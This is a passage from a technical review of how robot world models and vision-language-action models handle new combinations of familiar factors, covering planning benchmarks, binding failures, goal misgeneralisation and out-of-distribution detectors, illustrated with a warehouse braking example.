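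To test whether the combinations are unusual, the researchers joined the action, the agent's state and the objects' state into one list of 4 to 33 numbers. They estimated how dense the training data are around each list, then calculated the share of the variant's lists that lie above the sparsest 1%. A low share means that familiar values appear in rare combinations. This is weaker than showing that a combination never occurs, because a density estimate in 33 dimensions is rough and cannot establish a probability of zero.

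Cube-Diagonal also shows that whether a case counts as a new combination depends on how it is described. Gripping the cube by its edges counts as one because the gripper's angle and the cube's angle are each familiar. If the grip were described by the angle between gripper and cube, that angle would be an unseen value.

### Free movement and contact

The tests cover eight models, all trained only on the base tasks. Five learn from images. LeWorldModel, Sensorimotor World Model and DINO-WM predict a compact description of the next image, while DriftWorld and IRASim generate the image itself. The other three are simpler predictors that receive the true positions and angles from the simulator, so their failures cannot come from errors in interpreting images.

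In each planning test, the goal is a state that a recorded run reached 25 steps after the starting state, so it is guaranteed to be reachable. The planner tries 300 action sequences, improves them over 30 rounds, carries out the result for 25 steps and can then plan once more.

The table shows how many times larger the prediction error over five steps was on the variant than on the base task, as a range over the three predictors with the true state. The last two columns show average planning success in percent, on the base task and then on the variant.

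| Variant | Growth in error, true state | Planning, true state | Planning, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR-Route | 0.01–1.03 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 83 |
| Avoid-T | 1.2–1.3 | 91 → 100 | 58 → 25 |
| Avoid-Peg | 0.08–1.5 | 72 → 87 | 40 → 49 |
| Cube-Hop | 0.06–30 | 25 → 77 | 41 → 45 |
| Stack-T | 70–476 | 91 → 64 | 58 → 28 |
| Anti-goal | 13–52 | 91 → 79 | 58 → 34 |
| Extract-Peg | 3.6–54 | 72 → 20 | 40 → 14 |
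| Cube-Diagonal | 0.6–1,026 | 25 → 16 | 41 → 35 |

In the first four rows, where the agent moves freely, planning with the true state worked at least as well as on the base task. Part of the improvement probably comes from easier tasks, such as Cube-Hop, where the cube only has to stay where it is. In the last four rows, which involve contact, planning with all three predictors was worse on every variant, and the predictors' errors often grew by one to three orders of magnitude.

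How much the error grows depends heavily on how accurate the predictor was to begin with. On Extract-Peg, three predictors' errors grew by factors of 3.6, 20 and 54, but all ended at about 0.19. On Cube-Diagonal, one predictor's error fell, but its error on the base task had been about 1,160 times as large as the best transformer predictor's. So the predictors that were nearly perfect on familiar combinations did no better on these new ones than the predictor that had been poor from the start. This is a good reason not to rely on a low test error from ordinary recordings.

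Cube-Hop is an exception to the general pattern. For two of the predictors, prediction error grew 14-fold and 30-fold, yet planning success rose from 30% to 95% and from 21% to 58%. *AnyGoal* suggests that free movement often allows many routes to the goal, so the planner can succeed with imperfect predictions, while contact leaves fewer action sequences that work.

The contact variants may also be harder than their base tasks. Training a predictor on Stack-T itself and testing it there would show how much of the drop comes from the new combinations.

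### Problems with images

Four of the five image models did much worse on Avoid-T than on Push-T or failed completely. Predictors given the true state succeeded in at least 99% of attempts, so how the image models represent the scene is probably a large part of the problem. Positions of the agent and block that are each familiar can combine into an image unlike any in training. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes a related error in which a model given an unseen maze put the agent and goal in the right places but drew the walls of a maze from its training data.

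Sensorimotor World Model was the exception on Avoid-T, where its success rate stayed at 85%. It is also trained to infer which action led from one image to the next, so its description of an image has to keep whatever the action changes. This didn't solve the problem of contact, since its success rate on Stack-T was only 32%.

Good predictions also do not guarantee good plans. On TR-Route, no model's five-step prediction error grew by more than 8%, but three of the five image models planned worse. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, found one possible reason. They took a recorded action and its outcome, then searched for a similar action that the model rated as more likely to produce that outcome. When they carried out both actions in the simulator, the second often ended further from that outcome.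 Training Sensorimotor World Model to avoid such mistakes raised its success rate on a strict version of TwoRoom from 82% to 96%.

Random actions succeed in 30% of attempts on the standard version of TwoRoom and 43% on the standard version of Cube. *AnyGoal* reports no random-action baseline for its planning results and uses its own success criteria, so a score of 40% there is hard to interpret.

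### Testing whether the action matters

To look for ignored actions directly, the *AnyGoal* researchers kept the state fixed, replaced the recorded action a with each of nine familiar actions a′, and measured the average change in the model's internal representation φ:

S(s) = average over a′ of ‖φ(s,a) − φ(s,a′)‖

The score was lower where the experts' goal strongly constrained their behaviour, for instance as they approached the block in Push-T or carried the peg towards its slot. This fits the explanation that the model partly predicts what the expert would do, but doesn't prove it, because a low score can be correct. For example, several actions have the same effect when an agent is pressed against a wall.

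Hansen and Wang test whether a model uses the action by shuffling actions among recorded examples and dividing the prediction error after shuffling by the error before. If the ratio is below 1.1, they conclude that the model ignores the action. A model trained on 200 tasks had a ratio of 1.12 on ten unseen tasks, barely above that threshold. Sampling all training tasks equally often raised the ratio to 1.29. Fine-tuning on 50 human-played runs per task raised it to 2.42, and planning performance rose from 0.28 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

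New runs help because they add missing combinations, which reweighting old runs cannot do. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) describes a method that weights each recorded example by ν(a|x)/π_b(a|x), where π_b is how often the recorded behaviour takes action a in scene x, and ν gives every action the same probability. If there are ten possible actions and operators chose one of them 1% of the time, each example of that action counts ten times. If they never chose it, the denominator is zero and there is no example to weight. Sampling more predicted futures for that action would not help either, because this reduces the variance of the estimate but not its bias.

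Passing a sensitivity test is also not enough to show that a model's predictions are accurate. A model could respond to every braking command and still wrongly predict a stopping distance of 5 m for the fast, heavy run.

### When a new combination needs no extrapolation

*AnyGoal* describes a favourable case in which each part of the next state depends on only a few inputs. The researchers call the rule for each part a mechanism. A whole combination can then be new while every mechanism receives only inputs that it met in training. If mechanism k is wrong by at most ε_k on those inputs, the error of the whole one-step prediction is at most

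√(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_K²)

Contact makes this harder because the mechanisms change between regimes such as moving freely, touching and gripping. The bound therefore applies only if the model recognises the regime and has learned the right mechanisms for it. The researchers offer it as an illustration and do not claim that expert recordings are enough to find those mechanisms.

The braking problem happens to fit this case well. Suppose that slow is 1 metre per second and fast is 2. The recorded distances then imply that braking slows the robot by 0.5 metres per second every second with the light crate, at either speed, and by 0.25 with the heavy crate. At each moment, a model could predict the change in speed from the load and the brake command, and the change in position from the speed, so it would not have to learn how speed and load interact over the whole braking distance. On a fast run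 with the heavy crate, both predictions would use only familiar inputs. The robot would need 8 seconds to stop, at an average of 1 metre per second, so the model would predict the correct 8 m.

The recordings do not guarantee that the model will learn this structure, however. They show that speed does not affect the rate of slowing with the light crate, but they contain no such comparison for the heavy one. A network that also uses speed to predict the change in speed could fit them equally well and be wrong about the fast, heavy run. If the crate starts to slide only at high speed, the dynamics change and even the simple model fails. Small errors also add up. If the model predicts a loss of 0.28 metres per second instead of 0.25, its predicted stopping distance is 7.1 m, almost a metre short.

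*H3-World* (2026) gives an encouraging example from video games. Training covered 83 of the 135 valid combinations of character and camera commands, and the model correctly followed an unseen pairing of walking forward with a camera movement. The evidence is a set of example pictures, without a success rate. The two commands also affect largely separate things, which is close to the favourable case for handling unseen combinations.

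Developers can also use such independence to create training data. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (2020) swaps parts that do not affect each other between recorded moments. For example, if two balls roll without touching in two recordings, the first ball's movement from one can be combined with the second ball's movement from the other to make a valid new example. *MoCoDA* (2022) trains a model with this structure and uses it to generate examples, which also works when mechanisms share some inputs. This method requires knowing which inputs each mechanism uses.

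### Imagining goals that other recordings reach

World models can also improve a policy before anyone uses it. The generated goals that Lawson and colleagues use to train a policy come from such a model. In their method, TD-Aug, the model predicts a distant state directly instead of working through every step in between. It learns a distribution M over future states that satisfies

M(·|s,a) = (1 − γ) P(·|s,a) + γ E[M(·|s′,a′)]

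where P is the distribution of the next state. With probability 1 − γ, a sample from M is the next state, and otherwise it is a sample from M at the next state and action. In the point mazes, γ is 0.998, so a sample lies 500 steps ahead on average. If two recordings cross, a sample that starts in one can end up further along the other.

Half of the training goals came from this model and half from the recordings. The table shows the average success rate, in percent, on OGBench stitching tasks.

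| Task | Imitation | With imagined goals |
|---|---|---|
| Point in a medium maze | 55 | 99 |
| Point in a large maze | 26 | 97 |
| Point in a giant maze | 0 | 54 |
| Point in a maze with teleporters | 44 | 66 |
| Four-legged robot with images, two mazes | 29 | 56 |
| Robot arm, three tasks | 13 | 52 |

Imagining the future one step at a time averaged only 46% in the four point mazes and failed completely in the giant one. HIQL, which learns values, beat TD-Aug on the tasks with images, averaging 69%. On the robot-arm tasks, imitation of the original, longer recordings averaged 44%, so the imagined goals more than made up for the shorter recordings.

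These results are strong evidence about stitching recorded behaviour together in time. The arm tasks may also include arrangements of cubes or buttons that no recording contains, but there is no separate score for them. An accurate model would never generate the goal of running fast with a heavy crate, because no sequence of recorded behaviour leads to it.

### Planning towards goals outside the data

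*GOPlan* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an older method, uses learned models to plan whole trajectories. It first trains a policy that favours good recorded actions, along with several models that predict how the state changes. It then plans imagined routes to goals from the same recording as the starting state and from other recordings. If the models' predictions differ too much at any step, it discards the route. Otherwise, it can use the route to train the policy further. A second version, GOPlan2, also plans during use. It proposes 20 actions, simulates each ten times for 20 steps, and averages the actions, giving more weight to those with better results.

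They tested it on the kind of robot-arm tasks that Yang and colleagues used for GOAT. The table shows average return, which is higher when the robot reaches the goal sooner and stays there.

| Method | 4 familiar tasks | 10 tasks with new goals or starting positions |
|---|---|---|
| GOPlan2, with planning during use | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| GOPlan | 30.0 | 29.8 |
| WGCSL, weighted imitation | 29.5 | 29.1 |
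| Imitation with relabelled goals | 18.3 | 18.4 |
| GOAT | 37.7 | 26.1 |

GOPlan2 did best on the new tasks, but GOAT did better than GOPlan2 on the familiar ones. Planning during use added about 5 points on both kinds of task, so it seems to have helped the robot in general rather than specifically with new goals.

In this comparison, every method except GOAT did about as well on new tasks as on familiar ones. Even plain imitation did, although it had lost more than half of its success on new goals in the earlier GOAT study. The GOAT figures come from that study, while the others come from new experiments. The new tests may have been less demanding, which would make GOPlan2's lead over GOAT less meaningful.

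As in the GOAT study, the new tasks mostly involve unseen values, and planning between recordings is again stitching, so neither tests recombining attributes. For the fast, heavy delivery, GOPlan's filter would help only if its models predicted different braking distances. If they all learned the additive rule, they would all predict 5 m, and the filter would keep a plan that ends in a collision.

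## Robots instructed in words to do familiar things in new pairings

Many recent robots use a single network that turns camera images and an English instruction directly into movements, without planning with a learned model. Researchers call such networks vision-language-action models. Most consist of a vision-language model, which has already learned from large collections of pictures and text, and a second network called the action expert, which generates the movements. The action expert often uses diffusion or a related method called flow matching, in which the network learns which direction to shift random noise so that it becomes a recorded action. It generates a short sequence of movements, the robot carries out the first few, and the network generates a new sequence from new images.

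Developers adapt such a model to their own robot by training it further on demonstrations. The robot then takes requests in words, such as "put the wine bottle on the stove".

### Why demonstrations tie objects to places

A model can learn to ignore the instruction if each scene in the demonstrations always comes with the same one. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, describe the problem with Bayes' rule:

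π(a|v,ℓ) ∝ π_p(a|v) · L(ℓ|v,a)

Here v stands for the images, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action. The first factor is how often demonstrators took that action in such a scene, and the second is the probability of the instruction given the scene and the action. If a scene appears with only one instruction, the second factor is 1 for every recorded action, so the instruction makes no difference. World models can learn to ignore actions for much the same reason.

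Recording several instructions per scene helps, but language remains scarce. A demonstration with 200 images supplies 200 image-action pairs but only one sentence. Xu and colleagues argue that an action expert that starts from random weights therefore learns visual shortcuts, and that training it jointly with the vision-language model can damage that model's language understanding.

Fixed layouts add to the problem. In LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, each object starts within a region 2 to 5 cm wide. If the apple is always on the left, a model may learn that "apple" means "reach left".

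### Familiar objects in new places

Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, tested this with a simulated arm. Every instruction was to grasp one of five objects: an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug or a marker. Each object appeared in three of five regions of the table in the demonstrations, and in the other two during the test. The researchers trained SmolVLA, a fairly small model, and ran 100 attempts of each kind.

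| | Seen pairings | New pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Grasped the right object | 44% | 0% |
| Ended within 5 cm of the right object | 100% | 2% |
| Grasped any object | 57% | 31% |

The arm could still grasp things, but it almost never went to the right object. Picking one of the five regions at random would have put it near the right object about 20% of the time. The 2% rate suggests it was going to places where the object had been during training. On seen pairings, the instruction left three possible regions, so the model must have used the images to choose among them. What it learned from the images evidently did not carry over to the other two regions.

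In a separate test from the one with held-out regions, the researchers placed objects anywhere on a 35 by 50 cm area, and more data did little to help. SmolVLA grasped the right object in 2% of attempts after 10,000 demonstrations and in 1% after 100,000. The much larger π0.5 improved only from 4% to 6%. With random placement, the demonstrations can cover every pairing of object and place, so missing combinations do not explain the failure.

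The result is also weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that more data helps. By default, the researchers trained for 30,000 steps on batches of 128 examples, or 3.84 million examples in total. The 100,000 demonstrations contain about 5 million moments, so training with these settings would not have covered all of them even once. For π0.5, the researchers trained only the action expert and left the rest of the model unchanged.

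Emukpere and colleagues blame the low scores mainly on choosing the wrong target. Consistent with this, SmolVLA's success under random placement rose to 15% when there was only one object on the table. But 15% is still poor, and the arm ended near the object in only 38% of attempts. Finding a randomly placed object was apparently hard even without an instruction to interpret.

### Changing one factor at a time

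Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, tested several larger models on LIBERO. In three groups of familiar tasks, they changed either the destination, the object to move or the surrounding scene. A fourth group used objects the robot had never handled in training. Each group had four tasks, with 50 attempts at each. The table shows success rates as percentages.

| Model | Original tasks | New destination | New target object | New scene | Unseen object |
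|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.0 | 40.5 | 25.0 | 41.0 | 49.5 |
| X-VLA | 97.6 | 39.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 34.0 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.6 | 14.5 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 34.5 |
| π0 | 86.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 27.0 |

The last column concerns unseen values, but Zhang and colleagues include it in their average for composition, which is 39.0% for π0.5, 14.0% for OpenVLA-OFT and 13.0% for GR00T N1.7. Without it, the averages fall to 35.5%, 7.2% and 8.0%.

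Unseen objects were easier than new pairings of familiar ones, partly because the robot's usual movement still worked in one of the unseen-object tasks. In that task, a white bowl replaced the black bowl that the robot had learned to put on a plate, and π0.5 succeeded in all 50 attempts.

The instructions in the new scenes matched those in training word for word, yet two models failed all 200 attempts. Results also varied widely between tasks. In one new scene, π0.5 put the salad dressing in the basket in 42 of 50 attempts, but in another it never put the alphabet soup in the basket. An average of 41% is therefore a poor predictor of success on any particular new pairing.

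*Same Scene, Different Task* reports a similar drop on five new pairings of object and destination in a single LIBERO scene. Four models succeeded in 89% to 97% of attempts at the familiar pairings. On the new ones, π0.5 succeeded in 50.9%, π0-FAST in 19.5%, π0 in 2.9% and GR00T N1.7 in 2.0%.

The two studies used different trained copies of GR00T N1.7, both of which succeeded in about 95% of attempts at familiar tasks. When told to put the wine bottle on the stove, a new pairing, one copy succeeded in 21 of 50 attempts and the other in none of 150. The comparison is not exact, because the test scenes may have differed slightly, but one would expect such a difference if the demonstrations do not determine the behaviour on new pairings.

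### Going to the right thing and handling it

Zhang and colleagues split each stage of a task, such as grasping or placing, into two parts:

Pr(success) = β · γ

Binding, β, is the probability that the arm enters the area around the right object or destination. Competence, γ, is the probability that it completes the stage once it is there. If the arm goes to the right object 30% of the time and grasps it 90% of those times, it succeeds in 27% of attempts. Perfect binding would raise the success rate to 90%, while perfect competence would raise it only to 30%.

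To see which part of the task was failing, researchers moved the arm to a position from which demonstrators had usually grasped the instructed object, then let π0.5 continue without help. On eight tasks with a new target object or a new scene, π0.5 grasped the right object in 95.8% of attempts, compared with 64.5% without this repositioning. So π0.5 could usually grasp the object once the arm was in the right place.

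Success on the whole task rose from 34% to only 66.5%, because the arm still had to find the destination. In the scene where π0.5 had never got the soup into the basket, it now grasped the soup every time but still never delivered it. The same intervention lowered success on familiar tasks from 99% to 86%, so moving the arm can hurt performance when the model would have gone to the right place anyway.

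### Steering the arm without retraining

Zhang and colleagues propose ReGuide, a four-step program that runs alongside the unchanged model and intervenes only when something seems wrong.

1. It identifies the instructed object and destination and finds where they are.
2. It adds up the movements that the model has just generated to predict where the arm is heading. It compares this endpoint with the right object and with others, including those that the robot usually handled in the most similar training scene.
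3. If the arm is heading for the wrong object, approaching at a bad angle or making no progress, ReGuide moves it to a position and angle taken from the demonstrations.
4. It discards the old movements and returns control to the model. After that, it keeps the arm within the range of demonstrated motion and sometimes helps it release the object.

Zhang and colleagues also give a formula for the success rate of a stage with such a program. Let η be the chance that it misses a wrong choice, ν the chance that it intervenes when the choice was right, and γ′ the competence after an intervention. Then

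Pr(success) = β[(1 − ν)γ + νγ′] + (1 − β)(1 − η)γ′

With β at 0.3, both competences at 0.9 and one wrong choice in ten missed, success rises from 27% to about 84%.

Excluding tasks with unseen objects, ReGuide raised average success from 35.5% to 94.5% for π0.5, from 7.2% to 70.2% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 8.0% to 72.5% for GR00T N1.7. Performance on the original tasks changed by less than one percentage point. On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in 7 of 80 attempts at new pairings without ReGuide and 73 of 80 with it.

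Simply moving the arm to 25 cm above the right object, and later above the right destination, raised π0.5's average over all 16 tasks from 39.0% to 68.5%, about half of ReGuide's full gain. When the researchers kept ReGuide but replaced the model's own movements after the first intervention with a scripted descent and grasp, success fell from 94.5% to 38.1%, so success depends heavily on the model's skill at close range.

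However, ReGuide needs information that the model does not have. In the main simulated tests, it took the identity of the right object and destination from the task's specification and their exact positions from the simulator, so the hardest part of following the instruction was already done. With a camera-based detector instead, π0.5's average without unseen objects was still high, at 86.2%. ReGuide still needed the objects' dimensions in that setup, and it always needs the original demonstrations with the positions of the arm and objects.

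ReGuide also cannot make up for a skill the model lacks. With it, OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.7 each put a moka pot on a plate in only 2 of 50 attempts, while π0.5 succeeded in 49. In the warehouse, such a program could stop the robot from collecting the light crate by mistake, but it could not determine when the robot should brake with the heavy one, because the program's positions and limits come from the demonstrations.

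### Training on instructions that nobody carried out

*Same Scene, Different Task* describes CRAFT, a training method for improving binding. CRAFT pairs an image from a demonstration with an instruction for a combination that nobody demonstrated. This pair has no recorded action, but if the instruction calls for picking up the red cube, for example, other demonstrations show that action.

CRAFT cannot simply copy the action from one of them, because the cube may have been somewhere else. It therefore splits the input to the action expert into a skill description, computed from the images and the instruction, and a state description, computed from the images alone. It combines the skill description from the invented pair with the state description from a real demonstration r of the required skill, and minimises

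‖v(state from r, skill from the invented pair) − u_r‖²

where v is the action expert's output and u_r is the correct output for the real demonstration. The error is small only if the invented instruction produces a skill description that leads to the right movement.

The first test used cubes and plates in four colours. The demonstrations covered the four same-colour pairings, and the test covered the other twelve. No two of the demonstrated pairings share a cube or a plate, so an additive rule would determine none of the missing ones. CRAFT gets around this by using labels for the step the robot is carrying out and by assuming that the movement for the current step does not depend on the targets of later steps. A second test added a button to press, and the demonstrations covered only two of the eight combinations. The table shows the percentage of successes on new combinations. "Standard"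 is the best of three ordinary training methods.

| Model | Two steps, standard | Two steps, CRAFT | Three steps, standard | Three steps, CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 46.3 | 84.2 | 15.4 | 62.6 |
| π0 | 3.0 | 64.3 | 1.5 | 40.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 2.6 | 72.1 | 1.1 | 31.9 |

On a real robot arm, CRAFT raised success on new pairings from 9 to 43 of 60 attempts. Success on familiar pairings was 19 of 20 with or without CRAFT. The simulated results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the version of each trained model that did best on the same new combinations they report. But all the methods had this advantage, and the differences between them are too large for it to explain.

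CRAFT suits tasks in which a skill works in much the same way whatever it is combined with, such as placing a red cube or a blue one. For the instruction "fast, heavy", however, CRAFT would have to draw on fast runs with the light crate, in which the robot brakes later than it should with the heavy one.

### Training the movements before the words

Xu and colleagues change the order of training instead. Their method, APT, first trains the action expert on images and actions without instructions, while the vision-language model stays fixed. It then adds the instructions and trains both together. By then the action expert can already produce sensible movements, so joint training should do less damage to the vision-language model's language ability.

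In LIBERO-PRO, some instructions name a different object from the one the robot learned to move in that scene. On these tasks, π0.5 succeeded in under 1% of attempts on average. The best version of APT averaged 28%, a large improvement, but it still failed in most attempts.

Zhang and colleagues included APT in their own comparison, with mixed results. APT did better than π0.5 with new target objects (33.5% against 25.0%) and put the cream cheese on the plate in 49 of 50 attempts, compared with 9 for π0.5. But with familiar instructions in new scenes, it scored 1.5%, against 41.0% for π0.5.

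Xu and colleagues also report real-robot tests in which both models performed well. The robot had learned to store items in a box and to put objects on containers. Given one instruction at a time, neither model got noticeably worse when the researchers changed verbs and nouns and swapped objects, all familiar from training, between the two tasks. The results for swaps and wording changes are combined, so it is hard to tell how much recombination the tests involved.

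When a single prompt asked for both tasks in a row, π0.5 almost always failed, typically by trying to put everything in the box. APT still did well. This test is closer to stitching, since each task was familiar on its own.

None of these comparisons includes π0.7, the newer model from Ai and colleagues, so they may understate what the best current robots can do.

### The comparison with goal misgeneralisation

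When a robot skilfully puts the bottle in the wrong place, its error resembles goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding obstacles and enemies on the way. Another agent, which had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze, kept going to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.

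Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define the term so that it also covers systems trained without rewards. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new situation, a model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour fits a different task instead. They provisionally count a model as capable if developers could quickly tune it to do the task. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

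The robots meet part of this description. π0.5 could usually grasp the right object from a good starting position, which is evidence of capability. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, 84% of its failures on the new pairings ended with it completing another familiar task, nearly always one with the same object. For the other three models, the share was 58% to 68%. In the remaining failures, the robot completed none of the tasks the researchers checked for, and in some of these it simply failed to grasp the object.

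But a robot that finishes a familiar task may just be repeating a familiar movement, not pursuing the task as a goal. Moving the objects can help distinguish the two. The maze agent still reached its corner in mazes with new layouts, so it was doing more than repeating a route. When Xu and colleagues swapped the positions of objects and kept the instruction the same, π0 and OpenVLA failed every time, as expected of models that repeat movements. π0.5 succeeded in about a fifth of attempts, so it seems to adapt at least a little.

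The resemblance also reveals little about what happens inside the models. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) finds that the examples of goal misgeneralisation up to then conclusively showed only a pattern in behaviour. It adds that, in practice, a wrong goal can look like a lack of ability. Its example is a system that learned to call tumours malignant when the picture contained a ruler, and so would do badly at recognising malignant tumours elsewhere.

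The comparison still helps in deciding what to repair. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that making a system more competent can make things worse if it is doing the wrong thing. A better grasp would help a robot that drops the bottle, but a robot that takes the bottle to the rack instead of the stove would make that mistake more reliably.

Breaking the link in the training data can help with the second problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures, and more randomisation helped further. The robot studies do not measure how many demonstrations are needed to break the link between an object and a place. Moving an apple to another part of the table is easier and safer than the corresponding warehouse demonstration, a fast run with the heavy crate.

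## Detecting and testing requests that the data do not cover

If nobody is willing to record fast runs with the heavy crate, the robot needs a way to recognise that order as new before it sets off. Looking up each part of the order separately in the recordings is the obvious check, but it cannot detect a new combination of familiar parts. Fast runs make up 30% of the recordings, and so do runs with the heavy crate, so "fast, heavy" passes even though the two never occur together. The test variants in *AnyGoal* passed such checks on every factor, yet the models' predictions were badly wrong on some of them.

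Checking the whole combination works better. No recorded run was both fast and heavy, and a program can look this up before the robot moves. This check may be enough for orders made of two or three labels, but it becomes less useful as the number of attributes grows. With six attributes of five values each, a dataset of 1,000 runs leaves at least 93.6% of the 15,625 combinations empty, so the check would reject nearly every order, including many that the robot could carry out. The check also needs labels, which camera images don't come with.

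Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the same weakness in image recognition. Detectors that summarise a whole picture miss small differences, while detectors that check one patch at a time miss whether the patches belong together. In their example, each part of a cup looks much like part of a basket in the training pictures. They add a score for how well the arrangement of parts matches stored examples, so an odd arrangement counts as evidence that a picture is unfamiliar even if every part is normal. The score can show that a combination is new, but not whether it is dangerous.

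### Distance, density and novelty scores

Most warning signals reduce the robot's inputs to one number that should be low for familiar inputs and high for new ones. They usually start from an embedding, the list of numbers that the policy's network computes from the camera images and the robot's position.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares nine such scores. One sorts the recorded embeddings into 64 clusters and measures the distance from a new embedding to the nearest cluster centre. Another, logpZO, estimates density using a network trained to turn recorded observations into standard Gaussian noise. It scores a new observation by the squared length of the resulting noise vector, which tends to be longer for unfamiliar observations.

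Distance from the training data is a poor way to detect a new combination that is a small part of a large input. Suppose an embedding holds speed and load, each coded as 0 or 1, and 100 other numbers for things like lighting and position, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. Two recorded moments with the same speed and load are then typically √50 = 7.07 apart. If the data include no fast runs with the heavy crate, a moment from such a run is typically √51 = 7.14 from a recorded moment of a fast run with the light crate, which is only 1% farther.

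Random network distillation measures novelty with two networks. The first, g, has fixed random weights. The second, f, is trained to reproduce g's output on the recorded data, and the novelty score for an input x is ‖f(x) − g(x)‖. The score should be low on familiar inputs and high on new ones, but f may extrapolate correctly. If the output of g happens to be additive in speed and load, and f has learned an additive rule, the score will be zero on the unseen combination "fast, heavy". That would show that an arbitrary function was easy to extrapolate, but it would give no information about the brakes.

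Earlier work had found random network distillation too weak at telling familiar actions from unfamiliar ones. In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) traced the problem to how the random network combined its inputs. After they changed this, the method performed about as well as ensembles on D4RL. In *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024) used several random networks because the scores from a single one were inconsistent.

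*SAFE* (2025) compares many of these signals on robot arms that follow written instructions. The table shows how often, in percent, a detector scores a failed run higher than a successful one, so guessing would give 50. Each figure is averaged over four pairings of robot model and simulated benchmark.

| Signal | Tasks used to train the detector | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest recorded embeddings | 81.3 | 73.9 |
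| Density (logpZO) | 79.7 | 71.0 |
| Random network distillation | 74.6 | 66.0 |
| Distance to cluster centres | 64.4 | 58.4 |
| Variation among ten sampled actions | 71.3 | 70.8 |
| SAFE's own detector | 81.4 | 78.0 |

The first four signals lost 6 to 9 points on new tasks. With one robot model, random network distillation scored 46.9 on new tasks, slightly worse than guessing. SAFE's detector, a small network trained on both successful and failed runs, lost only 3 points, probably because failures in different tasks looked alike inside the robot's network. However, the new tasks were selected at random from the same benchmarks, so these figures do not show how well the signals detect unseen combinations.

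### Ensembles and the penalty r − λu

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Their predictions should be similar where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere, so the spread of the predictions estimates epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from missing data.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, use an uncertainty estimate to let an agent leave the recorded behaviour with some caution. The agent practises inside a learned world model, where it receives the reward

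r(s,a) − λ · u(s,a)

Here u estimates the model's error for action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty for uncertainty. Suppose a fast delivery earns 1 point and a slow one 0.6, λ is 2, and the slow delivery has no uncertainty. If u is 0.1 for the fast delivery, the penalty reduces its value to 0.8 points, and the agent still drives fast. If u is 0.3, its value falls to 0.4 points, and the agent drives slowly.

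The penalty has a theoretical justification. The return that the model predicts differs from the true return by γ times the sum of the model's errors in the value of the next state along the imagined run. Those errors can't be computed without knowing the true environment, but if no reward exceeds r_max, each is at most r_max/(1 − γ) times the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. If u is never smaller than that distance and λ = γ · r_max/(1 − γ), the penalised return is never higher than the true return, so maximising it raises a guaranteed minimum on the true return. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, λ is 99, so even an uncertainty of 0.01 subtracts 0.99 from the reward for a step, almost the largest reward possible.

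The proof requires that the error estimate u never understate the true error. In practice, Yu and colleagues estimate u from the models' predicted variance, which may understate it. Their method still did substantially better than earlier ones on D4RL, and also beat them on two tasks that differed from those in the data. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a version of the penalty to real robots.

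In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) measured how well several versions of u track the true error. They first trained models on one dataset and tested them on others recorded with the same simulated robot. For a harder test, they trained policies inside the models without any penalty, picked the five whose returns the models overestimated most, and replayed the imagined steps in the real simulator.

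The ensemble's standard deviation did best overall. Its rank correlation with the true error was 0.79 in both tests on one robot, Hopper, but fell from 0.82 to 0.61 in the harder test on another, HalfCheetah. The measure used in MOPO went from 0.71 to 0.73 on Hopper and from 0.78 to 0.58 on HalfCheetah. So u is informative, but it can become less reliable when a policy exploits the model's errors, which is when it matters most. Lu and colleagues also found that good penalties can assign high certainty to cases far from the data, which is fine if the model is right there.

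In the braking example, an ensemble of additive models agrees exactly on 5 m, so the uncertainty u is zero even though the prediction is 3 m too short. If each model learned from a slightly different sample of runs, its three distances might vary by 5 cm each, and the prediction 4 + 2 − 1 would vary by √3 × 5, or about 9 cm. Recording more runs of the same three combinations would reduce this uncertainty but leave the 3 m error unchanged.

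Adding multiplicative models to the ensemble would help. If half the models predicted 5 m and half predicted 8 m, the standard deviation would be 1.5 m. But developers would have to think of the right alternative in advance, because different random starting weights may not produce it.

### Failure detectors on running robots

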